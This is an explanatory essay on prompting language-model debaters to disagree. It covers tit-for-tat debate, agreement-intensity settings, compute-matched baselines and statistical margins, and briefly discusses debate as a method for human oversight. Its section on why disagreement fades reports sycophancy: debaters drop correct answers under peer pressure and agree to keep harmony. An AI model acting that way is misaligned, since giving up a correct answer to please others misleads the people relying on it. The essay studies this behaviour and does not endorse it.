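# Prompting Language Model Debaters to Keep Disagreeing: Methods and Evidence

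## Why do language model debaters have to be told to disagree?

In multi-agent debate, several instances of a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) answer the same question, then read one another's arguments and reply, until a vote or a judge decides the final answer. Each instance that argues is called a debater. Researchers proposed the procedure in 2023 to get better answers from existing models without retraining them. It needs only prompts, the written instructions a model receives along with the question.

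Without instructions to disagree, language model debaters tend to agree quickly, sometimes on the wrong answer. Designers therefore prompt for disagreement by telling one debater to object, telling all of them how much to agree, or assigning two opposing sides and a judge.

### A debate with no order to disagree

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) described the basic debate procedure that later experiments still use. Each debater first answers the question alone. The program then copies the other debaters' answers and reasoning into each debater's next prompt, and the debater gives an updated response. This exchange can repeat for as many rounds as the designer's budget allows.

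Their worked example is a school problem that asks for the total number of gems in a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One debater immediately gets the correct answer of 595, with 140 rubies and 280 emeralds. The other treats the number of rubies as unknown, tries some values and answers 225. After reading the correct solution, it corrects the number of rubies but wrongly subtracts 35 from the number of emeralds, which gives 560. After one more exchange, it answers 595.

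The debater does no new arithmetic in its final reply. It reports having reviewed the other solutions, agrees with the one that reached 595, and adopts that number. Doing so was right in this case, but the reply could have read the same if 595 had been wrong.

A debate system then has to turn several answers into one. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found three main methods: a majority vote, a judge (another model instance that reads the debate and decides), and consensus, where the debate ends once nobody objects. Almost all systems also stop after a fixed number of rounds. Debates are usually short even without that limit. In several of the experiments Tillmann reviewed, the debaters agreed within two or three rounds, and Du and colleagues mostly ran three debaters for two rounds to save money.

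### Debate for answers and debate for oversight

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed an older method, also called debate, to help a human supervise AI systems whose work the human cannot check directly. Two agents each give an answer and take turns making short statements, and then the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss.

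Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't need to know about passports beforehand, because each agent had a reason to bring up whatever weakened the other's case. The scheme depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter.

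Irving and colleagues proposed training their agents by self-play, with a reward for winning the debate. An agent that drops its answer halfway through loses, so the agents don't have to be told to disagree. In the gem problem, by contrast, the debate was meant to get agents to drop answers.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) makes the same distinction between debate that helps a judge assess answers and debate in which models revise their answers to improve the joint result. Prompts that tell models to disagree come mostly from work on the second kind, although some of its systems borrow the judge from the first.

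Recent results on oversight are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports tests on code and logic tasks whose answers a program can verify. A critic helped a weaker judge when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries had effects ranging from significant improvement to a loss of accuracy when weaker language models were the supervisors. Both papers examine whether a judge learns from opposition, which is a separate question from whether the debaters themselves end up with better answers.

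### Why designers want opposition

Copies of one model share their training and differ only in the randomness in how they generate text. When one copy makes a mistake, the others are likely to make the same one, so their agreement is very weak evidence that an answer is correct.

Even different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. This agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so using more accurate debaters doesn't remove the problem. Kim and colleagues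 compared distinct models, but it would be surprising if copies of a single model agreed less often when wrong.

Shared errors limit how accurate voting can be. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that any method that outputs one of the models' own answers can be right at most 1 − β of the time, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. In one of Chen's tests, on a pool of 67 models, β was 5.2 percent, more than double the 2.3 percent that a statistical model of their correlated errors predicted.

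A debate can in principle get past this limit, because a debater may revise its answer to one that nobody gave at the start. Du and colleagues found cases in which every debater started with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one. Such cases seem to me the best argument for telling debaters to disagree. If all the copies make the same mistake, none of them has a reason to object, but an instruction to find fault might expose the mistake.

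### Why it fades

Du and colleagues noted in 2023 that their debaters were "agreeable", and guessed that the cause was instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. These training stages teach a model to follow requests and to produce replies that people rate highly. Researchers now usually call the tendency sycophancy, meaning that the model fits its reply to the views it is given at the expense of the truth. They first studied it in conversations with human users, but in a debate those views come from the other debaters.

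Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define sycophancy between debaters as agreement that puts harmony ahead of the debater's job. They list several forms, including agreeing before any real discussion and following whichever peer sounds most certain. They attribute this sycophancy to training, based on earlier research about sycophancy toward users. Their own experiments varied the prompts but not the training, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

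To measure the damage, Yao and colleagues take the debates that open with a disagreement in which at least one debater is right, and count how many end without every debater on the right answer. They call this failure disagreement collapse. With two copies of Llama 3.3 70B on a test of everyday reasoning, 86 percent of such debates collapsed. With two copies of Qwen3-32B on a harder test of general knowledge, 63 percent collapsed, and adding a third copy lowered that to 32 percent.

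I would read these percentages with some care, because the measure combines two opposite faults. A debate counts as collapsed if the correct debater gives in, but also if the correct debater stands firm and the other never changes its position. Telling debaters to disagree might fix the first fault and make the second worse.

Debaters do sometimes give in, though. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which debaters switched from right answers to wrong ones under peer pressure, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Qian gave some debaters no instruction about tone and found their debate "largely consensual".

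### What a prompt for disagreement can change

If a designer tells debaters to disagree and the transcript fills with objections, the instruction has changed expressed disagreement, meaning what a debater says about another's argument. The debaters may or may not have changed their own answers to the original question, which would be a position change. Both measures differ from accuracy, the share of questions on which the final answer is right. Qian's experiment measures expressed disagreement and position change separately by having each debater report, alongside its reply, how far it agrees with the message it is answering and which answer it now holds. The experiment did not measure accuracy because it used opinion questions, which have no correct answer.

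A made-up question shows how much the three can differ. A coat costs $100. The shop raises the price by 20 percent and then cuts the new price by 20 percent. What does the coat cost now? The answer is $96, because the cut takes $24 off $120, but it is easy to answer $100 by mistake. Three debaters, A, B and C, discuss the question and then vote. C is the opposing debater and has been told to object.

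| Run | First answers (A, B, C) | What C writes | Last answers (A, B, C) | Majority before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96, 100, 96 | Finds fault with the wording of both the others | 96, 100, 96 | Right, then right |
| 2 | 96, 100, 96 | Tells A that a 20 percent rise and a 20 percent cut cancel out | 100, 100, 96 | Right, then wrong |
| 3 | 96, 100, 96 | Tells B that the cut applies to $120 | 96, 96, 96 | Right, then right |
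| 4 | 100, 100, 96 | Tells A and B that the cut applies to $120; only A accepts it | 96, 100, 96 | Wrong, then right |

C objects in every run, so counting objections can't distinguish the runs. Counting changed answers separates run 1, where nobody changed their answer, from the others. But it doesn't distinguish run 2 from run 4, even though the debate corrected the result in one and made it wrong in the other. In run 3, the objection was sound and B learned from it, but the vote would have been right without it. If runs like 2 and 4 were equally common over a thousand questions, many debaters would change their answers but accuracy would stay the same.

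### What a debate has to beat

The easiest comparison, between a debate and a single answer from one model, is misleading because the debate uses far more computation, which can raise accuracy even without discussion.

The standard way to show this is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), a year before the first of these debates. A program asks one model the same question many times, with some randomness, and takes the most frequent answer. The model generates each answer without seeing the others. Wang and colleagues reasoned that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach different answers. With 40 samples per question, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5 to 74.4 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.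 The method needs answers that a program can count, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It also cannot fix a mistake that most of the samples share, which is where a good objection ought to help.

In 2023, Du and colleagues compared debate with a vote among several instances. On GSM8K, a single answer scored 77 percent, the vote 81 percent and debate 85 percent, each give or take about four points. The gap between the vote and debate was much wider on plain arithmetic, where the vote scored 69 percent and debate 81.8 percent. But three debaters write six answers over two rounds, while a vote among three instances needs only three.

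Whether debate appears to help depends on the baseline, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) shows in *PACE* using data from an earlier experiment by Choi and colleagues. Averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a test, a single run was right 67.0 percent of the time and a debate among five debaters 71.5 percent, a difference of 4.5 points. But a plain vote over the five debaters' first answers, given before any discussion, scored 74.7 percent, so the discussion lowered accuracy by about three points. The vote also took less computation, since the debate had to produce those five answers before it could begin.

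A debate's win over independent sampling therefore counts as a gain only if the baseline used at least as much compute. A loss to a baseline that used no more compute than the debate is enough to rule out a gain.

Debate and voting can be matched on computation in more than one way. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) matched them on the number of answers, comparing three debaters over three rounds with a vote among nine independent samples, on 23 small models. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, one debater alone scored 69.9 percent, the debate 76.5 and the vote 76.8. The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but the debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) because its debaters reread one another's answers in every round.

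Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the fairer match. With K debaters and T rounds, where each debater reads only the others' latest messages, one debate costs as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent samples. Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample, prompt and answer together. Three debaters over three rounds come to 9 + 12r, so if the question and the answer are equally long (r = ½), the fair opponent is a vote of 15 and not of nine. If the debaters reread the whole transcript each time, the cost of the rereading grows with roughly the square of the number of rounds.

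There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that discussion alone will improve answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when all debaters receive the same evidence, their transcript cannot add any information about the answer beyond what the evidence already contains. The proof assumes an ideal reader, but real models do improve when they work longer on the same question. Experiments therefore have to test whether arguing is a better use of that extra work than sampling again.

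A prompt that tells debaters to disagree also needs to be compared with the same debate, with the same debaters and rounds, without that instruction. This comparison isolates the instruction's effect, but it can't show that the debate was worth holding, because the instruction could improve a poor debate that still performs worse than a vote that uses less compute.

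## How does a tit-for-tat debate work, and how much opposition worked best in it?

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) built a debate in which a prompt instructs one debater to disagree with the other. They also tried milder and harsher instructions to find how much disagreement works best. Their first version came out at about the same time as the work of Du and colleagues, and they published the final version, with a larger set of questions, in November 2024.

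In this design, "tit for tat" means that the debaters rebut each other in turn. In game theory, the phrase names a strategy for repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The opposing debater here instead disagrees from its first message, whatever the other side wrote.

### Degeneration of thought

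A model can try to improve its answer without a second debater by criticising the answer itself and then writing a new one, a method called self-reflection. Liang and colleagues found that this often fails. Once a model is confident in an answer, it produces no new ideas when it reflects, even if the answer is wrong. They named this degeneration of thought.

One of their examples is a puzzle about two circles. Circle A has a third of the radius of circle B and rolls around the outside of B, without slipping, until it returns to its starting point. How many times does A turn? Dividing B's circumference by A's gives 3, which was the answer GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model behind most of the experiments, gave. The right answer is 4, because the trip around B adds one more turn. In its self-reflection, the model reported that it understood the problem, had used the correct formula for the circumference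 and had calculated correctly, and it kept the answer 3. The formula and arithmetic were correct, but the model had calculated the wrong quantity, and its self-reflection didn't examine that choice.

To measure the problem, Liang and colleagues had models debate or reflect for five rounds and labelled by hand whether each position opposed the one before it. Self-reflection produced little disagreement. In the first version of the paper, they used only questions the model had initially got wrong, so a model that agreed with itself was repeating a mistake.

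Liang and colleagues suggest three causes: biases from training, a resistance to changing an answer, and a lack of outside feedback. A second debater supplies the outside feedback. To examine the other two causes, they compared self-reflection with debate on a translation test. Human annotators found that 29.0 percent of the translations went against common sense after self-reflection and 24.8 percent after debate. Diversity, scored as 100 minus a measure of how much the wording of two translations overlaps, was 19.3 with self-reflection and 49.7 with debate. But in a debate, this score compares the first debater's translation with that of a debater prompted to disagree, so a high score would be expected if the second debater simply followed its prompt. The error rate is better evidence, though it improved far less than the diversity score.

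Degeneration of thought and the sycophancy described earlier may have the same cause, although they seem to contradict each other. A model on its own holds on to its answer for too long, while debaters in a group often give up theirs too easily. In both cases, the model may be going along with whatever answer is already in its context, whether its own or another debater's.

### The debate step by step

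The design uses three copies of a model, two as debaters and one as a judge.

1. Both debaters get the same opening instructions, the "meta prompt". It welcomes them to a debate competition and states the question. It also tells them that they need not fully agree, because the aim is to find the correct answer.
2. The affirmative debater speaks first. Its own prompt only asks it to express its viewpoints, so its first message is more or less the model's ordinary answer.
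3. The opposing debater reads that answer. Its prompt is "You disagree with the affirmative side's points. Provide your reasons and answer."
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides whether it contains a correct solution. If so, the debate ends. If not, the debaters go another round, and each reads everything written so far. After three rounds the judge has to choose an answer from the transcript.

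In Du and colleagues' procedure, debaters disagree only if they have independently reached different answers. In tit-for-tat debate, the opposing debater never answers the question independently. Its prompt, set before the affirmative debater writes anything, tells it to disagree. The opposition is unconditional because this instruction stays the same whether the affirmative answer is right or wrong.

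Assigning the debaters opposing sides also gets a second answer out of the same model. Liang and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token. Without assigned sides, two copies would get the same prompt, write nearly the same answer, and have little to debate.

The opposing debater's two prompts are somewhat inconsistent, because the shared instructions only allow disagreement, while the debater's own prompt states that it disagrees. A debater that concedes a good point follows the shared instructions but arguably violates its own prompt.

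Liang and colleagues call the affirmative debater the "devil" and the opposing debater the "angel", because they expect the affirmative side to make mistakes and want its opponent to correct them. *Should we be going MAD?* (2023) describes the same design with the names swapped.

### Alice's walk

Alice walks up a hill at 1 m/s and down it at 3 m/s. What is her average speed for the whole walk? The affirmative debater averages the two speeds and answers 2 m/s. This is wrong because Alice spends three times as long going up as coming down, so the slower speed should count for more.

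The opposing debater rejects the answer, but for a poor reason. It objects that the problem does not give the distance, and claims that the average speed depends on knowing it. It offers no answer of its own, although its prompt asks for one. The next message in the transcript contains the missing idea, which is to divide the total distance by the total time, with both legs equally long. The opposing debater calls this a good point and drops its objection. If the path up the hill has length d, the walk covers 2d and takes d/1 + d/3, so the average speed is

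2d / (d + d/3) = 2d / (4d/3) = 1.5 m/s.

The distance cancels out, so Alice's average speed never depended on it. The judge repeats the calculation and declares the opposing debater right.

The opposing debater was right to reject 2 m/s, but it had not yet found the error. Its objection reopened the question, and the exchange that followed led to the solution. The objection was unsound, but it did no harm because the first answer was wrong. If the affirmative debater had started with 1.5 m/s, the same complaint about the missing distance would have counted against a correct answer.

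Other objections were better. In another transcript, a ton of apples that is 90 percent water dries until it is 80 percent water, and the debaters have to find the new weight. The affirmative debater answers 1.125 tons, which would mean that drying made the apples heavier. The opposing debater immediately points out that the solid part still weighs the same. It weighs 0.1 tons, which is now a fifth of the total, so the apples weigh half a ton. Liang and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often an objection is this good.

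### The arithmetic results

These puzzles are typical of *Counter-Intuitive Arithmetic Reasoning*, a test Liang and colleagues created in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. The first version of the paper used 50 questions, and the final version used 200, including some the researchers wrote as variations on others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for both versions.

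| Method | 50 questions (2023) | 200 questions (final version) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo alone | 20.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, chain of thought | 24.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, self-reflection | 20.0 | 27.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, self-consistency | 30.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, debate | 36.0 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4 alone | 52.0 | 51.0 |

Chain of thought means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Debate did better than every other method that used GPT-3.5-Turbo, but GPT-4 on its own did much better. The final version used the March 2023 releases of both models, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

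Debate's lead over self-consistency is small in absolute terms. In the first version, it was three questions out of 50. In the final version, debate got 74 of 200 questions right and self-consistency got 59. If the methods had been tested on separate samples of 200 questions, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine. Both methods answered the same questions, which probably makes the comparison more precise. But the questions are variations on one puzzle, so they provide less evidence than 200 unrelated puzzles would.

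Self-consistency also helped little on this test. It gained only 1.5 points over a single chain-of-thought answer, probably because Liang and colleagues picked questions that invite a shared mistake. They also say they generally ran their experiments at temperature 0. If they did so for self-consistency too, the samples would have been nearly identical and voting among them almost pointless.

By the paper's count, debate generated only 2.46 times as many tokens as a chain-of-thought answer, compared with 1.83 times for self-reflection. A vote among three samples would be a fair comparison on that measure, but the count leaves out the tokens that the debaters and the judge had to read. The 2.46 figure suggests that most debates were short, because even one round takes three messages, two from the debaters and one from the judge.

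### The translation results

The other main test, *Common MT*, consists of Chinese sentences that require common sense to translate correctly. One sentence literally tells someone to "eat up" an enemy division, but the verb here means "destroy". GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 translated it literally, and so did GPT-3.5-Turbo after self-reflection. In the debate, the opposing debater proposed "eliminate" and argued that the literal verb did not suit a military context. The judge had no preference after the first round and chose "eliminate" after the second.

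Three professional translators rated the translations from 1 to 5 without knowing which method produced each one. The test has three parts: sentences with an ambiguous word, sentences with ambiguous grammar and no context to settle it, and sentences with ambiguous grammar and some context.

| Method | Ambiguous word | Ambiguous grammar, no context | Ambiguous grammar, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
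| GPT-3.5-Turbo alone | 3.14 | 3.43 | 3.57 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, self-reflection | 3.43 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, debate | 3.78 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4 alone | 3.41 | 3.63 | 3.65 |

With debate, the older model scored higher than GPT-4 on all three parts, though by only 0.04 and 0.02 points on the last two. Debate also raised scores on two automatic measures of translation quality, COMET and BLEURT. On ambiguous words, COMET rose from 80.3 to 82.0, matching GPT-4, and BLEURT rose from 68.2 to 70.9, compared with 70.1 for GPT-4. Liang and colleagues put more weight on the human ratings because the automatic measures barely change when a single word is mistranslated.

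Debate raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's translation ratings by 0.64 points on ambiguous words, 0.24 on ambiguous grammar without context and 0.10 on ambiguous grammar with context. The gain was largest where the model's own translations were worst. Liang and colleagues also tested two small open models, Vicuna-7b and Vicuna-13b, whose translations rated lower than GPT-3.5-Turbo's on every part of the test. Even so, debate raised their ratings by only 0.04 to 0.16 points; telling a debater to disagree helps little if it can't come up with a better translation.

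### Would it work where first answers are usually right?

Liang and colleagues chose both tests because their obvious answers tend to be wrong. This makes sense for studying degeneration of thought, but it favours any debater told to disagree. GPT-3.5-Turbo alone got 74 percent of the arithmetic questions wrong, so a debater that rejected all its answers without reading the questions would have been right about three-quarters of the time.

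A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that the first answer is right. Let g be the share of wrong first answers that the debate corrects, and h the share of right first answers that it spoils. The debate then changes accuracy by

(1 − p)g − ph.

Debate improves accuracy only if g/h is greater than p/(1 − p), where g is the rate at which it corrects wrong answers, h is the rate at which it spoils right ones, and p is the share of first answers that are right. On the arithmetic test p was about 0.26, so the threshold is 0.35, and a debate could spoil right answers at nearly three times the rate at which it corrects wrong ones without lowering accuracy. If 70 percent of first answers are right, the debate has to correct wrong answers at more than twice the rate at which it spoils right ones.

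The 11-point gain on the arithmetic test is therefore not enough to judge how good the debate was. The debate could have produced that gain by correcting 15 percent of the wrong answers without changing any right ones to wrong, or by correcting 22 percent of the wrong answers while changing 20 percent of the right ones to wrong. On a test where 70 percent of first answers are right, the first pattern would raise the score by four or five points, and the second would lower it by more than seven.

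Liang and colleagues partly agree with this interpretation of their results. In their translation debates, the judge chose the opposing debater's answer more often than the affirmative debater's, and they believe this preference explains much of the improvement.

Debate also beat chain of thought on more ordinary tests, which is the best evidence that the gains are not just a product of the trick questions. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, debate scored 73.8 percent and chain of thought 70.2. On AddSub, which has simpler arithmetic problems, debate scored 92.1 percent and chain of thought 87.3. On three tests of symbolic reasoning, the gains were between 1.6 and 8.8 points. The AddSub result is especially informative because so few first answers were wrong. If the chain-of-thought score is a fair guide to the first answers, debate spoiled at most 9 percent of the right ones, even if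 it corrected every wrong one.

But these extra tests compare debate only with chain of thought and self-reflection, not with self-consistency, so the opposition may explain little of the gains on ordinary questions. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) later criticised debate research in general for using weak baselines and too few benchmarks.

### Four levels of opposition

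To find out how much disagreement works best, Liang and colleagues tested four versions of the sentence in the shared instructions that tells the debaters how much to agree. They numbered the versions from 0 to 3.

| Level | Wording | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Both sides must reach a full consensus on every point of the debate" | Forbids disagreement |
| 1 | "Most of the debate should be characterized by disagreements", with a little consensus on minor points | Demands disagreement on most points |
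| 2 (default) | "It's not necessary to fully agree with each other's perspectives", because the aim is the correct answer | Allows disagreement |
| 3 | "Both sides must disagree with each other on every point of the debate", with no consensus at all | Demands disagreement on every point |

Liang and colleagues found that the debaters needed some encouragement to disagree in order to translate well. The harshest prompt produced a disagreement level of 0.988, where 1 would mean that the debaters opposed each other every time, but it did not produce the best translations. Liang and colleagues concluded that a debate needs a "modest" level of tit for tat.

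The levels are not numbered in order of strength. Level 1 demands disagreement through most of the debate, whereas level 2 only says that full agreement is unnecessary. Going by the wording, the order from mildest to harshest is 0, 2, 1, 3. Anyone who copies the default setting, level 2, is therefore using the mildest of the three levels that allow any disagreement, even though its number suggests fairly strong opposition.

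The four sentences also differ in more than strength, since only the default mentions finding the correct answer. If it does better than level 1 or level 3, that could be because it reminds the debaters of their goal, not because it asks for less disagreement. A cleaner experiment would put the same reminder in all four.

Liang and colleagues describe changing the shared instructions, not the prompt that tells the opposing debater it disagrees. If that prompt stayed in place at level 0, the opposing debater was told both to disagree with the affirmative side and to agree with it on every point. Poor translations at this level might then come from the contradiction rather than from a lack of opposition. Isolating the effect of the order to disagree would also require removing it from the opposing debater's own prompt.

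The experiment also covers only the sentences with an ambiguous word, the part of the translation test where GPT-3.5-Turbo did worst alone and gained most from debate. Strong opposition should help most on these sentences, so it is more telling that total opposition fell short even there. The result is much weaker evidence about the best level of opposition for other tasks. If most first answers are right, even a modest instruction to disagree could be too strong.

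Liang and colleagues speculate that total opposition does worse because debaters who never find common ground become polarized and argue to win rather than to find the truth. The experiment did not test this, and other possible explanations do not depend on the debaters' motives. A debater that must dispute every point has to attack the correct parts of a translation as well as the mistakes. In "eat up an enemy division", for example, only the verb is wrong. The affirmative debater may also not accept a good correction. Total opposition might also make debates last longer, and in a separate experiment Liang and colleagues found that forcing extra rounds made translations worse. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to count, at each level of opposition, how many rounds the debates lasted and how often a correct translation came up and then lost.

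## What happens when the level of agreement is set by a number?

Liang and colleagues set the level of disagreement with four differently worded sentences. In *Are we going MAD?*, Smit, Duckworth and colleagues (2023) instead used a number, telling debaters "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time". They called X the agreement intensity. On medical questions, they got their best result by asking for 90 percent agreement, which removes nearly all the opposition.

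The first version of the paper covers only medical questions. The final version appeared in 2024 as *Should we be going MAD?* (MAD stands for multi-agent debate). It adds other subjects, including the counter-intuitive arithmetic test that Liang and colleagues wrote.

### Two-sided debate on medical questions

Using mostly GPT-3.5, Smit and colleagues first compared several kinds of debate with methods without discussion. Their main test was MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, each with four or five options. They call Liang and colleagues' two-sided debate Multi-Persona and Du and colleagues' procedure Society of Minds.

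The Multi-Persona prompts are close to the originals, except that they welcome the debaters to a "medical question answering competition" and ask for a multiple-choice letter.

Smit and colleagues swap the names that Liang and colleagues gave the debaters, calling the affirmative debater the "angel" and the opposing debater the "devil". Advice about how agreeable the devil should be therefore applies to a different debater in each paper.

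In the final version, Multi-Persona got at best 58 percent of the MedQA questions right. A single GPT-3.5 agent and self-consistency each got 60 percent, and Medprompt, which combines several prompting techniques without debate, got 65 percent. Multi-Persona's final answers were also less accurate than the affirmative debater's opening answers, so ending the debate after the first message would have scored higher and cost less.

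Requiring a debater to disagree is hard to do well on multiple-choice questions. If the affirmative debater is right 60 percent of the time, an opposing debater that always picks a different option can be right at most 40 percent of the time, and only if it chooses the correct option every time the affirmative debater is wrong. If it guessed among three remaining options, it would be right about 13 percent of the time. The judge would then have to recognise the few good objections among many bad ones.

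Multi-Persona did worse still in the first version of the paper, with a best score of 51 percent. The best single agent scored 56 percent, self-consistency 59 and Society of Minds 61. Smit and colleagues tried twelve configurations of Society of Minds and only three of Multi-Persona, but the extra chances at a lucky high score can't explain the gap between the two, because even the worst Society of Minds configuration scored 57 percent.

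Allowing more rounds didn't help either. Multi-Persona scored 51 percent with a limit of two rounds and 50 percent with a limit of four. Running all of MedQA cost only slightly more with the higher limit ($15.08 rather than $14.41), which suggests that the judge usually ended the debate within two rounds.

The choice of prompt also made a large difference without any debate. In the first version, single GPT-3.5 agents scored between 49 and 56 percent depending on the prompt, and Google's PaLM 2 scored between 14 and 49 percent. Guessing would score at least 20 percent, so the 14 percent result probably includes many answers that the scoring program could not read. Any improvement from rewording a debate prompt should therefore be compared with the improvement from rewording a single agent's prompt.

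### From agreement as a symptom to agreement as a setting

Smit and colleagues recorded the final scores and counted how many debaters changed their answers, how many agreed at the end, and how often others had "bullied" a debater into a change. They compared three runs of each debate system. The more accurate runs often had more debaters changing their answers, and they generally ended in more agreement, except with Society of Minds.

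These comparisons can't show that agreement improves accuracy. Debaters that reason well tend to reach the same correct answer, so accuracy could be causing the agreement. Varying the prompt is a better test because it changes the level of agreement while the model and the questions stay the same.

Smit and colleagues raised X from 0 to 100 percent in the best configuration of each of three debate systems, testing them on 376 medical questions. Multi-Persona improved by about 15 percent and Society of Minds by about 5 percent. The third system, ChatEval, in which debaters comment on one another's answers without assigned sides, barely changed. The gains are probably in percentage points, since Smit and colleagues also describe the gap between scores of 51 and 61 percent as "about 10%".

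Multi-Persona had the most room to improve because it was the only one of the three that ordered a debater to disagree. Asking that debater to agree 90 percent of the time reverses its original instruction. The experiment is therefore better evidence against ordering a debater to disagree on these questions than for any particular level of disagreement.

Smit and colleagues then ran Multi-Persona on the full MedQA test at the 90 percent setting, where the "devil" mostly agreed with the "angel". Multi-Persona had earlier lost to a single agent, but with this setting it beat Medprompt and got the highest score in their benchmark.

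On counter-intuitive arithmetic, by contrast, debates with low agreement did better. One would expect this on a test whose questions tend to prompt wrong first answers. A level of agreement that works on medical exams can therefore work poorly on trick questions, even with the same model and debate procedure.

The 90 percent setting also worked for GPT-4 on MedQA, but it transferred poorly to Mixtral, an open model from Mistral. In *DebateLLM*, the code library released with their paper, Smit and colleagues present the GPT-4 result as a sign that such settings carry over to more advanced models. One success and one failure are weak evidence for that, especially since GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 came from the same company and may simply have responded to the sentence in similar ways.

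### What can 90 percent mean on a single question?

An instruction to agree 90 percent of the time describes behaviour over many questions, but each debate covers only one. The debater has no record of its other debates, so it can't take into account how often it has already disagreed.

It could in principle follow the instruction by chance, agreeing at random with a probability of 90 percent. Suppose the affirmative debater's first answers are right with probability p, and the debate ends on that answer whenever the opposing debater agrees. Let c be the accuracy of the final answers when the opposing debater objects at random, and x the share of questions on which it agrees. The accuracy of the whole system is

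xp + (1 − x)c.

Accuracy is linear in x, so the best setting is always one of the two extremes. If p is 60 percent and c is 45 percent, accuracy is 45 percent with no agreement, 58.5 percent with 90 percent agreement and 60 percent with full agreement. At full agreement, the debate returns the affirmative debater's first answer. Random agreement can therefore undo the harm from bad opposition, but when opposition does harm on average, it can't make the debate more accurate than that first answer.

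The tuned debate scored well above the single agent, so the opposing debater was probably more selective than this. It may have agreed with most answers and objected mainly where it saw a problem. If so, the prompt helped by letting the debater agree when it saw no problem.

A model could also interpret the number in other ways. Suppose the affirmative debater chooses option B and gives several reasons. A debater told to agree 90 percent of the time might accept B but dispute one of the reasons, treating the number as the degree of agreement within a reply. It might write in a friendlier tone and still choose C. Or it might take the number as a hint that the other debater is usually right, and object only when it has strong evidence.

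The last possibility fits the results best. GPT-3.5's first answers were mostly right on MedQA, where high agreement settings worked better, and mostly wrong on counter-intuitive arithmetic, where low settings worked better. A hint about the other debater's reliability would help in both cases if the number were high when that debater was usually right and low when it was usually wrong. The number wouldn't have to be precise, since 90 percent overstates how often GPT-3.5 is right about medicine. But the experiment can't separate this explanation from the others, because it varied only the one sentence.

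A cleaner test would measure the different kinds of agreement separately. It could use a method from Qian's experiment, in which a separate model rates how far a reply supports the other debater's central position, without seeing the instruction about tone. The rater has to ignore politeness, and it can rate a reply with reservations about minor details as strong agreement. With such ratings and the debaters' answers, researchers could tell whether a higher X changes the tone, the substance or the answer.

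Smit and colleagues measured how much agreement their prompts produced. The first version of their paper compares accuracy with how often all debaters agreed at the end of a debate. In the final version, they conclude that the agreement a prompt induces in the first round predicts accuracy better than the number in the prompt, though they give no statistic comparing the two. The conclusion is plausible, because a model may treat "90%" as only a rough guide, and the same number may produce different amounts of agreement in different models. It therefore makes sense to measure how much agreement the prompt produces in a new model before relying on the number.

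High first-round agreement isn't a sensible goal in every debate design, however, because it means different things in different designs. In Multi-Persona, the opposing debater has already read the affirmative answer, so its first reply shows how it responded to the instruction. In Society of Minds, the debaters give their first answers independently, so their agreement reflects more about the difficulty of the question. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that the accuracy of the first answers and the number of debaters were the strongest predictors of success on logic puzzles, and that moderate variety in the first answers also helped.

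### How much of the gain could be chance?

The standard error of a score on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy. The table uses p = 0.5, which gives the largest error, and shows 95 percent margins in percentage points. The last column applies to two scores from separate sets of questions.

| Questions | Margin for one score | Margin for the difference between two scores |
|---|---|---|
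| 50 (counter-intuitive arithmetic) | ±14 | ±20 |
| 376 (medical questions used for tuning) | ±5 | ±7 |
| 1,273 (full MedQA) | ±2.7 | ±3.9 |

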